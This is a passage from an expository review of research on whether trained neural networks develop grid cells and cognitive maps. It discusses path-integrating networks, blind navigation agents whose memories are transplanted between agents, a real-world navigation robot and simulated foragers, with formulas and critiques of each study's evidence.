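### Eleven thousand networks

Also in 2018, Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei reported that grid-like patterns like those in DeepMind's network had unexpectedly appeared in recurrent networks they had trained to track position from velocity. Several later papers made similar claims, and together the papers suggested that any network that learns path integration will develop grid cells.

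Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested this by training more than 11,000 networks. They varied the type of network, the training method and how the network had to report its position. Most of the networks learned to track position to within 10 centimetres. Of those, fewer than 10% had even one unit with a gridness score above 0.8, the paper's threshold for a possible grid cell. The researchers concentrated on settings that had produced grid cells before, so the share would probably have been lower in a broader sample.

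Whether grid cells developed depended on the training target. They did not develop in networks that had to report two coordinates, or a distance and an angle, or in networks of the standard design whose targets were simple bumps of activity. Hexagonal patterns appeared consistently only when each simulated place cell had a peak of activity surrounded by a dip, a shape the programmers made by subtracting a wide bump from a narrow one.

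The mathematics of older, hand-designed models of grid cells shows why the dip matters. In those models, each neuron excites its near neighbours and inhibits those further away, and the strength of the connection at distance d is

f(d) = α₁ exp(−d² / 2σ₁²) − α₂ exp(−d² / 2σ₂²)

Here α₁ and α₂ are the heights of the narrow and wide bumps, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their widths. Activity that repeats at regular intervals grows at a rate that depends on

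F(k) = α₁σ₁ exp(−σ₁²k² / 2) − α₂σ₂ exp(−σ₂²k² / 2)

where k is 2π divided by the spacing. Without the wide bump, F is largest when k is 0, which means that the activity is uniform and there is no grid. Suppose instead that the widths are 10 and 20 centimetres and the narrow bump is twice as tall. Along a line, the two terms then cancel when k is 0, and F is largest for a pattern that repeats about every 65 centimetres. In a trained network, the similarities between the target patterns for different places have the same effect as these connections.

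The choice of target therefore largely determines the grid. When Schaeffer and colleagues made the targets wider, the grid spacing increased. Each network developed a single spacing, whereas a brain has several modules with different spacings. The researchers also tried more realistic place cells, which varied in width and sometimes had several bumps. The networks still tracked position accurately, but the grids disappeared.

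### The defenders' replies

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, defend the link between path integration and hexagonal grids but criticize the earlier networks. They found that Cueva and Wei's grids were square and that DeepMind's units had gridness scores no higher than those of smoothed random noise, a more demanding comparison than the rearranged patterns Banino and colleagues had used. When a simulated animal walked out through a gap in the arena wall, the activity of DeepMind's network usually froze instead of continuing to track the animal's position.

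Sorscher and colleagues predict that wide bumps without a dip give square grids, and that adding the dip gives irregular patterns. If the units also cannot have negative activity, just as real neurons cannot fire at a negative rate, their theory predicts hexagonal grids. They found all three patterns in three different network designs, and found that penalising large weights helped the networks track position outside the training arena.

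This helps explain the hexagons, but it does little to show that path integration causes them. One of the three designs received place-cell activity as its input and did no path integration, yet it produced the same hexagons. In the arena, networks allowed negative activity could also track position with low error, although their gridness scores were lower.

*Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) continued the argument. By their account, the defenders replied that the theory had already covered the critics' results, that the grids survived changes in the width of the target, and that, with the right settings, simple bumps could produce grids. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that the defenders had tested widths of only 11 to 13 centimetres. When the critics repeated their own tests over a wider range, using networks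 as large as the defenders', the grids were again highly sensitive to width.

The defenders had also released a program that produced grids from simple bumps. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, these grids were square, and the program used a more elaborate network like DeepMind's, with half the units switched off during training. Reducing this dropout or changing the learning rate made the grids disappear without affecting how well the network tracked position. This is probably the most telling result for the DeepMind case, because the grids were supposed to explain that ability.

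### Where the dispute stands

In their 2026 review, Dorrell and Whittington accept part of each side's argument. They do not think the need for finely tuned settings is fatal, since the brain could use those settings. They are more troubled by the dip, because real place cells fit a simple bump better. But they regard the link between grid cells and path integration in animals as well established. In one experiment, removing a type of receptor disrupted grid cells but left other spatial cells intact, and the animals became worse at path integration.

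In their view, the best theories combine path integration with an accurate code for position and with biological limits, such as firing rates that are low and never negative. So grid cells may well be how mammals track their position, even though training a network to track position is not enough to produce them.

Some recent work studies the units together instead of one at a time. A grid pattern repeats, so an animal that leaves one edge of the repeating tile enters at the opposite edge. Joining the opposite edges of a tile makes a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, and recordings from grid cells in the same module trace out this shape. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Principle of Isomorphism*, cite simulations suggesting that successful path integration depends more on the units jointly forming a coherent torus than on the exact pattern of any one unit. In their own model,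 which had a torus built in, hexagonal patterns appeared only when the torus was of intermediate size. The patterns became square when it was large and diffuse when it was small. A population of units can therefore have the right overall structure for path integration even if none of them looks like a textbook grid cell.

Comparing whole networks with brain recordings also has problems. A 2021 study by Aran Nayebi and colleagues used the activity of path-integrating networks to predict recordings from the entorhinal cortex of mice, and the best networks did almost as well as recordings from other mice. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that the networks scored well because their activity was varied, which gives a statistical fit more patterns to combine. They measured this variety with the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where each λ is the amount of variation along one independent direction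 of the activity. The ratio is 10 if the variation is spread equally over ten directions and 1 if it is all in one direction. Networks with higher ratios predicted the mouse recordings better. Schaeffer's group called this preliminary evidence, but other groups have since found the same relationship for vision and hearing.

Units that resemble brain cells are neither necessary nor sufficient for a usable map. Thousands of Schaeffer's networks tracked position without grid-like units, and some agents form maps without being trained to report their position. DeepMind's first network had grid-like units before it had encountered a goal, an inner wall or a second room, so those units could not have contained a map of any of these. The best evidence that the finished agent navigated by a stored position is that it went to the wrong place when the researchers swapped the goal code, and this evidence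 does not depend on any of its units being grid-like.

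## Blind agents that remember houses they have walked through

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, looked for knowledge of where walls are, which DeepMind's researchers had not tested in their agent. Wijmans and colleagues trained blind agents to cross unfamiliar houses, then tested whether the memory one agent had built up on a trip could help another make the same trip by a shorter path. It helped considerably, and the paper was one of four to win an outstanding paper award at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, according to Georgia Tech's *Like Humans and Animals, AI Agents Find Their Way Through Memory*.

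### The task and the agent

The task is called PointGoal navigation. The agent starts in an unfamiliar building and has to reach a point given as coordinates relative to the start, such as 5 metres north and 2 metres west. Anderson, Chang and colleagues proposed common standards for this kind of research in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018). They noted that the task is trivial in an empty space, but that no system at the time could do it in a realistic, cluttered building.

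The agent is a simulated cylinder, 20 centimetres wide and 1.5 metres tall, that moves through three-dimensional scans of real buildings. At each step it can go forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. It succeeds if it chooses to stop within 20 centimetres of the goal in at most 2,000 steps. It trained in 483 scenes for about two billion steps. The test used 18 other scenes, with 56 runs in each and goals between 1.2 and 30 metres away. In every test run the shortest walk was at least 10% longer than the straight line, so the agent could never go straight to the goal.

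At each step the agent receives the goal's coordinates, its own position and heading relative to the start, its last action, and a signal when the goal is less than half a metre away. It has no camera and no sense of touch. Wijmans and colleagues describe this as sensing only its own movement, but the program adds up the movements without error and gives the agent the total, so the agent doesn't have to do path integration itself.

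Finding the agent's position, heading or goal in its memory would be little evidence of a map, because the inputs already contain them. A map would have to contain the locations of walls and openings, which the inputs do not provide. The agent can learn about a wall only by walking into it and detecting that it has moved less far than it should have.

The network that chooses the actions is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a kind of recurrent network that learns what to keep and what to overwrite. It has three layers of 512 units, and each unit carries two numbers from one step to the next, so the whole memory is 3,072 numbers. The program clears this memory at the start of every run. Nothing in the design resembles a grid or a floor plan, and the training never required the network to produce one.

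The agent learned from reward alone. If d is the length of the shortest walk to the goal, the reward for any action other than stopping is

r = (d before the action − d after it) − 0.001

A step of 25 centimetres along the shortest route therefore earns 0.249, and a turn on the spot loses 0.001. Stopping at the goal earns 2.5. Because the program measures d around the walls, the agent loses reward for walking into a dead end even if this brings it closer to the goal in a straight line. The reward depends on the true floor plan during training, but the agent never receives the reward as an input, and there is no reward in the test houses.

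This design rules out two of Bennett's simpler explanations. The agent cannot steer by a familiar landmark because it is blind, and it cannot be repeating a route it learned in training because the house is new. It could still use path integration, so the experiments need another way to show that path integration is not enough to explain its behavior.

### Measuring how direct a path is

The success rate does not show whether an agent took a sensible route, so Anderson and colleagues proposed a measure called SPL, short for success weighted by path length. For N runs,

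SPL = (1/N) Σᵢ Sᵢ ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

where Sᵢ is 1 if run i succeeds and 0 if it fails, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest possible path and pᵢ is the length of the path the agent took. (An appendix to the blind-agent paper prints "min" in place of "max", which would give every successful run a perfect score.)

Suppose an agent makes three runs. In the first, it walks 16 metres to reach a goal 10 metres away, which scores 10/16, or 0.625. In the second, it reaches the goal in 10 metres when 8 would have been enough, which scores 0.8. In the third, it gets lost and scores 0. Its SPL is the average, (0.625 + 0.8 + 0)/3, or 0.475. Wijmans and colleagues multiply SPL by 100, so they would report 47.5.

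Very different agents can have the same SPL. An agent that takes the shortest path half the time and fails otherwise scores 0.5, and so does one that always arrives but walks twice as far as necessary. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) also points out that turning on the spot doesn't lower the score, because only distance counts, and that a small detour lowers it much more on a short trip than on a long one. SPL is therefore a poor way to compare agents tested on different sets of routes.

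### Better than an all-knowing Bug

The blind agent reached the goal in 95.1% of runs, with an SPL of 62.9. Wijmans and colleagues compared it with two other agents.

| Agent | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Blind agent | 95.1% | 62.9 |
| All-knowing Bug algorithm | 100% | 46.0 |
| Agent with a depth camera | 94.0% | 83.0 |

Like the blind agent, the Bug algorithm receives only its own position and the goal's. It heads for the goal and follows any wall in its way until it is past the obstacle, but it has no information about whether to go left or right. In the version in the table, a program with access to the house's layout chooses the direction, but the paths were still much less direct than the blind agent's.

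Like the Bug algorithm, the blind agent spent most of its time near walls, although its reward favoured speed. It had practised in hundreds of buildings, however, and could have learned habits that the algorithm lacks, such as when to stop following a wall. Beating the Bug algorithm shows that the agent navigates well, but a policy with only good habits and a rough record of recent bumps might also beat it.

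In a separate experiment, blind agents trained in a single scene, with coordinates that stayed the same from run to run, did not follow walls. They took almost perfect paths, with an SPL of 99, but failed every time in a new building. Training had stored the scene's layout in the network's weights.

The agent that trained in many buildings has to learn about a new one during its visit, and its memory does at least record collisions. A linear probe of the memory identified whether the last action had caused a collision with 98% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe using only ten of the memory's 3,072 units reached 96%. In a plot, the activity of these ten units formed four clusters, one for collisions, one for clear steps forward and two for turns.

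The paper reasonably calls these units collision-detection neurons. The agent has no collision sensor, so the network must have compared the agent's actual movement with the movement its last action should have produced. That comparison requires only the last action and two successive positions. An untrained network might also have kept traces of this information, but the researchers compared the probe with guessing, not with an untrained network. They also did not change the ten numbers to see whether the agent would behave as if it had hit something. Detecting a collision as it happens does not show that a unit records where the wall was.

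### How far back the memory reaches

To find out how much of its past the agent uses, Wijmans and colleagues limited its memory to the last k steps. Before each action, they cleared the memory and fed in only the k most recent inputs. With k at 1, the agent almost never reached the goal, even though it still received its position, its heading and the goal's location. So path integration without memory is nearly useless in these houses. Performance improved until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, in which the agent walks 89 metres on average.

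This test puts the agent in an unfamiliar situation, because it learned to act with a full memory. With a shortened one, it behaves as if the run had just begun in the middle of the house. Some of the drop in performance could come from this mismatch rather than from the missing information, so the researchers also trained new agents with a fixed memory limit from the start. These did better than the original agent under a limit, but even those with 256 steps of memory did worse than the agent with no limit. The researchers could not train agents with longer limits because the computation required grows in proportion to the length of the memory.

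The 1,000-step figure is therefore approximate, but the agent clearly benefits from information hundreds of steps old. That information need not be a map, since an agent trying to get round a long wall could gain a lot just from remembering that it had already tried the left-hand side.

### Giving one agent's memory to another

The central experiment follows the logic of Menzel's study of chimpanzees that took shortcuts to hidden food instead of retracing the experimenter's path. An agent walks from a starting point S to a target T in an unfamiliar house. The researchers then copy its final memory into a probe agent, a second blind agent with the same design but its own weights. They place the probe agent at S, facing the same way the first agent was when it finished, and send it to T. In another version, the probe agent starts at T and has to get back to S.

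The probe agent has never been in the house either, so any information it has about the layout when it starts must come from the transplanted memory. It learned to use such memories in the training houses. The probe's rewards had no effect on the first agent, so the first agent was not trained to store anything for the probe to use.

With the transplanted memory, the probe agent scored an SPL of 85.0, compared with 62.9 for the first agent. It rarely followed walls and took much more direct paths. It did equally well, within the margin of error, on the way back from T to S.

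The gap of 22 points is larger than the memory's actual contribution. The probe agent could be tested only on runs the first agent had completed, since a failed run left no completed trip to repeat. On those runs, the first agent's own SPL was about 66 (62.9/0.951). The probe agent had also received its own training, on trips the first agent had finished, and its starting heading might have given it some information about the route.

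A fairer baseline is a probe agent with all these advantages but no useful memory. Wijmans and colleagues trained two kinds. One started with its memory set to zeros. The other started with the memory of an untrained network that the researchers had led along the original agent's path, giving it exactly the same inputs.

| Agent | Memory at the start | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, all runs | Empty | 62.9 |
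| First agent, completed runs | Empty | about 66 |
| Probe agent | Empty | about 72 |
| Probe agent | From an untrained network | about 72 |
| Probe agent | From the first agent | 85.0 |

The first agent's memory therefore raised the probe agent's SPL by about 13 points and its success rate by about 4 points, which is still a large gain. The probe agent with an empty memory had equally precise information about its position and the direction of the goal, so path integration cannot explain the difference. The untrained network had received the whole journey as input, so passing the journey through a recurrent network is not enough to produce the gain. The first agent must therefore have learned during training to store something about the house in a form that another network could learn to use.

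The researchers also point out that a blind probe agent with a transplanted memory scored about as well as the best sighted agents, but they go too far in concluding that the memory is "as valuable as having vision". The sighted agent was on its first visit to the building, while the probe agent had a memory from another agent's visit. Anderson and colleagues had asked researchers to report how much an agent has already experienced of a test building, and to treat a first visit and a visit after a recorded tour as different conditions.

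More importantly, the first agent may not use its memory the way the probe agent does. Training may have taught the probe agent to extract information that the first agent stored but never used to plan a path. The memory limits show that the first agent depends on old information, but not that this information includes the layout. The researchers could have returned the first agent itself to S with its memory intact, but a failure would prove little because it had never trained for a second trip.

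The researchers could also have given the probe agent a memory from a different house. If it then tried to walk through that house's doorways, its mistakes would show that it was following a stored layout, much as DeepMind's agent revealed its stored goal by going to the wrong place. The actual transplant shows that changing the agent's memory improves its route, which probing the memory could not show. But it compares a whole memory with none, so it does not test whether a particular change to the stored layout produces the matching change in the route.

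### Shortcuts made by forgetting

The first agent's paths contained many excursions, in which it wandered off, found no way through and came back. The researchers marked these by hand in 216 runs and found at least one in about 62% of them. The average excursion took 101 steps and covered 8.2 metres. A probe agent could save a lot of distance by leaving them out.

To measure this, Wijmans and colleagues calculated the distance between the two agents' paths in both directions. Let D(A, B) be the average walking distance from each point on path A to the nearest point on path B. If the first agent walks 10 metres along a corridor and goes 4 metres into a side room and back, its path is 18 metres long. If the probe agent walks only the corridor, every point on its path lies on the first agent's path, so D(probe, first) is 0. The 8 metres in the side room are on average 2 metres from the corridor,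 so D(first, probe) is (8 × 2)/18, or about 0.89 metres. The difference between the two values measures how much of the excursion the probe agent skipped.

In the test houses, this gap was 0.52 for probe agents with the first agent's memory, 0.23 for those with an untrained network's memory, and 0.21 for those with none. The results for the return trip were almost the same. So leaving out excursions accounts for at least part of the gain in SPL.

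The first agent seems to have already left excursions out of its memory. The researchers trained decoders, small networks that work like probes but need not be linear, to predict where the agent had been some number of steps earlier. For a position 100 steps back, the average error was 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres for a decoder given the memory from a different run. The errors were larger for positions on excursions, and a decoder that marked the agent's past path on a plan was also less confident about the stretches where the agent had wandered off.

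Wijmans and colleagues present this as evidence that the agent's map depends on its task, since a dead end is no use to an agent on its way to T. The observation also suggests a simpler explanation of the transplant: the memory might hold little more than the successful route, with the dead ends left out, as a chain of positions measured from S. Tolman would have called that a strip map. Such a chain would work equally well in either direction, because the program gives the probe agent its position in the same coordinates. It would also resemble the stored journeys that Bouchekioua and colleagues use to explain rats' shortcuts without a metric map.

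The researchers would reply that the probe agent also crosses ground the first agent never touched, for instance by cutting diagonally across a room where the first agent walked around two sides of it. They measured this on runs where the first agent had taken a less direct path than average. The probe agent averaged 0.32 metres from the nearest point on the first agent's path on the way from S to T, and 0.55 metres on the way back. They conclude that the memory includes guesses about which unexplored spaces are free to walk through.

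These distances are small, though. A third of a metre is little more than one step forward and less than two body widths. An agent that followed a chain of remembered positions but cut the corners between them would stray about as far. An agent with no memory of the house would presumably stray from the path too, but the researchers do not report how far. The finding fits a memory that includes some free space around the route, a little more than a strip, but doesn't require one.

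They also tried to predict where the first agent would go next. The decoder did better than chance at ten steps ahead but not further ahead, largely because it failed to predict when the agent would have to turn back. This would be expected if the agent finds dead ends by entering them, and it suggests that any map the first agent has covers mainly places it has already been.

### Reading a floor plan from the memory

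The researchers recovered floor plans from the memory of a blind agent. They trained a decoder to turn the 3,072 numbers in the agent's memory at the end of a run into an occupancy map, a top-down 96 by 96 grid that marks each cell as free or blocked. The decoder predicted the map only within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. The researchers tested it on 5,000 runs in houses that neither the agent nor the decoder had trained on.

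Each map's score was its intersection over union, which is the number of cells included in both the prediction and the truth divided by the number included in either. If 100 cells are really free, the decoder marks 80 as free, and 45 of those are right, the score is 45/(100 + 80 − 45), or 33%. Maps decoded from the trained agent's memory scored 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% for maps decoded from the memory of an untrained network that had followed the same paths.

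The difference is large and consistent, so training made the layout easier to recover. But an overlap of a third is far from a reliable floor plan, and some of the correct parts come from the decoder rather than the agent's memory. For example, when the agent had walked close to one wall, the decoder often drew a parallel wall that the agent had never touched, making a corridor. The decoder had learned from the training houses that walls often come in pairs. Wijmans and colleagues accept this, and describe the agent's memory as necessary but not sufficient for the predictions.

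The decoder was also far more powerful than the linear probes in the taxi study. It had many layers and produced a whole image, so it could have built the map itself from a trail of positions and collisions in the agent's memory. A useful control would have been a second decoder of the same design that received the agent's logged path and collisions directly. If its maps had been just as good, there would be no reason to think that the agent itself had combined the trail into a layout.

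Overlap with the true floor plan may be the wrong thing to measure. In *Learning with a Mole*, Bono, Antsfeld and colleagues (2024) turned the transplant into a training method, in which a blind helper agent starts with a sighted agent's memory and has to navigate using only that. They found that how closely a decoded map matches the building does not always track how much the memory helps an agent navigate. The transplant is therefore the better evidence of the two, because it measures the memory's usefulness for navigation.

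### No clear map in an agent with a depth camera

Several networks with cameras but no mapping component had already learned to navigate new buildings extremely well. Based on their own result, Wijmans and colleagues suggest that such networks succeed because they build maps in their memories. However, when the researchers looked for a map in one of these networks, they did not find convincing evidence.

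The researchers could not use the transplant on the sighted agent, because its first trip is already close to perfect and leaves a probe agent almost nothing to improve. They instead trained a map decoder on the memory of an agent with a depth camera, which measures the distance to whatever is in view. The result depended on which score they used.

| Memory | Overlap with the true map | Accuracy averaged over free and blocked cells |
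|---|---|---|
| Trained sighted agent | 40.1% | 61.8% |
| Untrained network | 42.9% | 53.1% |

These two scores can easily disagree. Suppose 43% of the cells are free and a decoder marks every cell as free. Its overlap score on the free cells is 43%, but its average accuracy is 50%, because it gets every free cell right and every blocked cell wrong. The untrained network's results look rather like this. If so, accuracy is the more trustworthy score, and the sighted agent's memory contained a modest amount of information about the layout. The researchers report only overlap for the blind agents. It would be useful to know whether the blind agents' advantage is as clear in average accuracy.

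The researchers suggest that an agent with a camera has easier solutions than building a map, and that blindness removed them. A sighted agent may need to remember only a rough graph of how rooms connect, since it can see the details when it gets there. This is plausible, but if blind agents build detailed maps because they have no alternative, we can learn little from their maps about why sighted agents do well.

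Later results for agents with cameras are mixed. Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, found the structure of the scene in the memory of a sighted robot. But *Object Goal Navigation with Recursive Implicit Maps* (2023) compared memories for finding objects in scanned buildings, and an ordinary recurrent memory did worst on every measure. Even a structured memory of the same size, with only one map cell, did better, and larger maps did better still. *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise reports better long-distance navigation after adding spatial structure to the recurrent units. A network like the blind agent's can evidently learn to store something about a layout, but it is not necessarily well suited to the task.

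### How far this falls short of O'Keefe and Nadel's map

Wijmans and colleagues use "map" for any spatial representation that supports intelligent behaviour such as taking shortcuts. They acknowledge that their results do not fully meet the definition in O'Keefe and Nadel's 1978 book. As they read it, an animal with a cognitive map can reach a goal from any starting place without being told where that place is. They also take the definition to refer to a particular mechanism, place cells and grid cells in the hippocampus, although nobody had discovered grid cells in 1978. They make no claim about how the blind agent's network stores its spatial information.

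The requirement about the starting place is the more serious of the two for an artificial agent. The blind agent never has to work out where it is, because the program supplies its position and heading at every step. In a further experiment, the researchers gave a probe agent the first agent's memory but no position or heading, so it had to navigate using that memory and the actions it had taken. It often succeeded on trips of up to 5 metres and did worse on longer ones.

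This test is harder than it may sound because the probe agent had no position readings and could not notice when a wall had stopped it. It had to avoid walls or allow for them in advance. But its movements were free of error, and it needed an extra reward during training for turning the right way. The return trip was easier because the probe agent could make progress just by turning round and walking forward. It also always began at one end of the first agent's journey, so it did not have to recognise an unknown place.

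Every trip also began and ended at a place the first agent had started from or aimed for. No probe agent had to go from S to another room the first agent had passed through, or start halfway along an excursion. Such trips would distinguish a map of the house from a record of one good route through it. A broad map would help with them nearly as much as with the original trip, while a memory that drops excursions would probably help much less when the new destination lay on one.

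## A robot and a simulated forager that can see

Wijmans and colleagues found no convincing map in the memory of their agent with a depth camera. Two 2025 studies looked for spatial knowledge in other sighted agents, a real robot crossing unfamiliar buildings and a simulated animal searching for food. Both agents' memories held some spatial information, but the robot's covered only a few metres and a few seconds, and the forager's depended on an extra training target that taught the network its own position.

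### A robot trained in simulation

Janny and colleagues studied a wheeled robot at NAVER LABS Europe, a French research laboratory, over 262 runs in a real building. A single network turned the sensor readings into motion commands, with no separate program for mapping or planning. The network had trained only in simulation, yet the robot reached its goal in 92.5% of real runs.

The robot has a colour camera facing forwards and four depth cameras facing in different directions. A program condenses the depth images into a scan of the distance to the nearest obstacle in each direction around the robot. The robot's recurrent network also receives the goal's coordinates and estimates of the robot's position and movement (odometry). It combines these inputs with its memory, and the policy then picks one of 28 combinations of forward speed and turning speed. Besides the usual reward, the training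 included an extra target that taught the network where the goal lay relative to the robot. Finding the robot's position or the direction of the goal in the network's memory would therefore be weak evidence of an internal map, as with the blind agent.

According to NAVER LABS Europe's *Out of the box robot navigation and spatial AI*, the trained network ignored the colour camera altogether and relied on the scan. This probably helped it in the real building, because simulated scans, unlike simulated photographs, look almost exactly like real ones. When the researchers forced a network to use the camera, it did very well in simulation but failed completely on the real robot. The successful robot sees only by measuring distances, so it can't recognise a corridor by a poster on the wall, which would be one of the easier ways to work out where it is on a map.

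### Predicting its own motion

Most navigation simulators move the agent instantly to wherever its last action should take it. The Naver researchers added inertia, friction and motor response, so that a command to speed up or turn took effect gradually, as it does on a real robot. An agent then has to anticipate where its current motion will carry it in order to steer well.

Janny and colleagues tested how sensitive the network was to its various inputs and concluded that it had learned to do this in the manner of a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving object. A Kalman filter first predicts the new position from the old one and the last command, then corrects the prediction with a sensor reading. In one dimension, if the prediction is x and the sensor reads z, the corrected estimate is

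x + K(z − x), where K = P / (P + R)

P is the variance of the prediction's error and R is the variance of the sensor's error. Suppose a robot starts 10 metres along a corridor and drives at 1 metre per second for 0.3 seconds. The prediction is 10.3 metres, and the sensor reads 10.5. If P is 0.04 and R is 0.01, K is 0.8 and the estimate is 10.46 metres, close to the reading. If the sensor is much noisier and R is 0.16, K falls to 0.2 and the estimate is 10.34 metres, close to the prediction.

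The network could behave like this without calculating any variances. But NAVER LABS Europe describes a problem that supports the idea that it had learned a model of the robot's motion. The real robot has a safety program that slows or stops it near obstacles. When the simulator did not include this program correctly, the robot hesitated at doorways, tried several times to get through and sometimes turned back, because the program kept overriding its commands. After the researchers added the program to the simulator, the robot passed through smoothly. The robot had hesitated where a wrong expectation about its own motion would make it hesitate, much as the desert ants' searches shifted with the error in their compass.

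This is knowledge of how the robot moves. It would help with path integration in any building, but it does not include where a particular building's walls are.

### A few metres and a few seconds

The researchers trained a probe to draw an occupancy map of a 3 by 3 metre area from the robot's memory. The memory held some of the structure of the scene, but much of an area that small is already visible in the current scan, so the most interesting part is what the sensors can't see. The probe made large errors there. A robot that stored what it saw as it drove could have filled in some of that hidden part from earlier scans, so the errors suggest that the map the probe recovered came largely from recent sensing. The missing information may still have been in the memory in a form that the probe couldn't read.

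The researchers also tried to predict the robot's future positions from its memory, up to 20 steps (about 6 seconds) ahead, and found what they call somewhat precise plans over a limited horizon. At 1 metre per second, the robot covers 6 metres in that time, which may well take it through a door into the next room. But a robot with inertia can't change course at once, so its speed and direction are enough to predict much of its path over the first second or so. Accurate predictions further ahead are better evidence that the memory contains an intended route, though they could also come from the position of the goal and a habit of steering towards open space.

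The researchers also tried erasing the robot's memory, but this is a less specific test. It removes both the robot's estimate of its own motion and anything it has stored about the building, so any drop in performance need not come from losing a map. Changing only one stored fact would be more informative, and researchers have since done this with the recurrent memory of game-playing agents.

### Tunnel vision

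Janny and colleagues saw no evidence that the robot made correct long-term plans. On some runs it showed what they call "tunnel vision", continuing along a poor route when it should have looked for another. A robot with a usable map of the building would be less likely to do this, at least in parts it had already visited, because the map would show that the route led nowhere useful. A robot with only a local map would probably do it, because there may be no sign within a few metres that the whole direction is wrong.

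A robot can fail in this way and still have a high success rate, because it can reach most goals in an ordinary building by heading roughly the right way, avoiding obstacles and trying again when it gets stuck. To find out whether it had a plan, the experimenter has to look at runs where the obvious direction is wrong.

The researchers did find a hint of longer-term knowledge in the robot's value estimate, the network's running forecast of the reward still to come. In one run during a crowded demonstration, two routes led to the goal. The robot first chose one through a door, but people were blocking the door. It went south instead, and the forecast fell. It then tried to get through to the north, but glass panels stopped it, and the forecast became negative. When the robot turned back, the forecast rose sharply, before the robot had got any closer to the goal. It returned to where people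 had blocked its way, tried another door and reached the goal.

A forecast based only on the distance to the goal would not have jumped at that moment, so the jump seems to have reflected the robot's change of course. But it doesn't show that the memory held the other door's location or a path to it. The forecast is a single number estimating how well the robot is likely to do, and the network could have learned from thousands of simulated dead ends that turning back usually helps. The evidence also comes from a single run that the researchers interpreted afterwards, and NAVER LABS Europe lists long-term planning from vision as future work.

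### Foraging in a large arena

The robot only had to reach one goal whose coordinates it knew. A foraging animal has to find food, leave it and later find its way back. To study this behaviour, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) built a simulated world, ForageWorld, in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*. The arena is a grid of 96 by 96 squares, but the agent sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it, about 1% of the arena. It has to eat cows, drink from lakes, sleep and avoid predators. The cows live in scattered patches that run low as the agent eats and refill slowly, so it can't just stay at the first patch it finds. After each death it starts again in the middle of a new arena with a different layout.

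At each step the agent earns 0.5 points if its health, food, water and energy are all above half, and less if any falls below. It earns nothing directly for exploring or returning to a patch. The network's memory is a recurrent layer of 512 units. The researchers trained the network for 3 billion steps, then froze all its weights before testing it in new arenas.

Trained agents began each life by walking in loops that started and ended near the centre, each in a new direction and usually wider than the last. The researchers compare these loops to the searches of ants displaced from their nest. After covering much of the arena, the agents switched to travelling fairly directly between patches they had found. *ForageWorld*, an earlier summary of the project by Badman, Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2025), reports direct trips to patches the agent had not seen for hundreds of steps. Agents without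 a recurrent layer did much worse and often got stuck walking in small loops.

These return trips are good evidence of spatial memory, because they go well beyond what a reactive policy could do with a view of 99 squares. But desert ants also return directly to feeders, so the trips alone don't show that the agent knew what lay between the patches.

### Reading the past and the future

Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the agent's position a given number of steps in the past or future, using only the 512 numbers in the recurrent layer. They fitted each probe to the first three quarters of an agent's life and tested it on the last quarter. They compared the probes with a baseline calculated from how far the agent moved on average.

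The probes were more accurate than the baseline for positions up to 50 to 100 steps in the past or future. They worked when the researchers expressed position relative to the starting point, an allocentric frame, but did no better than chance when position was relative to the agent. A single probe worked across many arenas, so it didn't rely on the features of any particular one. Removing about 90% of the network's connections during training made the probes somewhat more accurate without harming performance.

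The fixed setup makes the allocentric result less surprising. Every arena has the same size and orientation, and every life begins at the centre. The agent therefore has a built-in sense of north and can track its position by counting its steps in each direction.

Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) call the readings of future position "a strong indicator of planning", but future position could be readable for other reasons. An agent that remembers a patch and walks towards it one step at a time follows a predictable path even if it never planned one. A probe that can read the agent's position and destination will predict where it will be in 50 steps. The agents also spend about 26% of their time asleep and unable to move, and a sleeping agent's next position is easy to predict. A better test would compare the probe with another that received the agent's recent movements, its destination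 and whether it was asleep.

### What the position target supplied

The network was also trained under supervision to estimate its position. An extra output gave the agent's coordinates relative to the starting point, and training penalised the squared distance between this estimate and the true position. Unlike the blind agent and the robot, the agent never received its coordinates as an input, so it had to do the path integration itself. But the training specified exactly what the network should track, as DeepMind's did with its simulated place cells. Tang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Forager*, which introduces a simpler foraging test, point out that the agent's training needed privileged information about its true position.

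When the researchers trained agents without the extra target, the probes could no longer read past or future positions better than chance. The main evidence about what the network encodes therefore depends entirely on that target. One of the factors in the study of patch choice, the error in the agent's estimate of its position, also depends on it, because an agent without the extra output makes no such estimate. Without the target, performance also got worse in large arenas, but not in small ones.

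The target's effect on behaviour is less clear. The paper reports that removing the target had little effect on the agents' movement patterns, whereas Badman and colleagues found that agents trained with it explored more of the arena. If agents can forage in much the same way without a readable position, they either don't need one for most of what they do or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Agents need memory with or without the target, since a network with the target but without recurrence had nowhere to keep a running position.

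The researchers also changed their description of the agents. The earlier summary has "internal maps" in its title, but the full paper says that the agents "do not yet use structured maps" and proposes map-like designs for future work. The later wording fits the evidence better. The probes recovered the agent's position, but nobody tried to recover the layout. The researchers could not have recovered it in detail, because their program did not record the exact locations of all the trees, rocks and lakes.

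### How the agents chose a patch

Simmons-Edler and colleagues studied what influences a forager's choice among the patches it remembers. They fitted a statistical model to 7,978 cases from five agents to predict, from each patch's history, whether the agent would choose it. They treated each choice as made 50 steps before the agent ate there.

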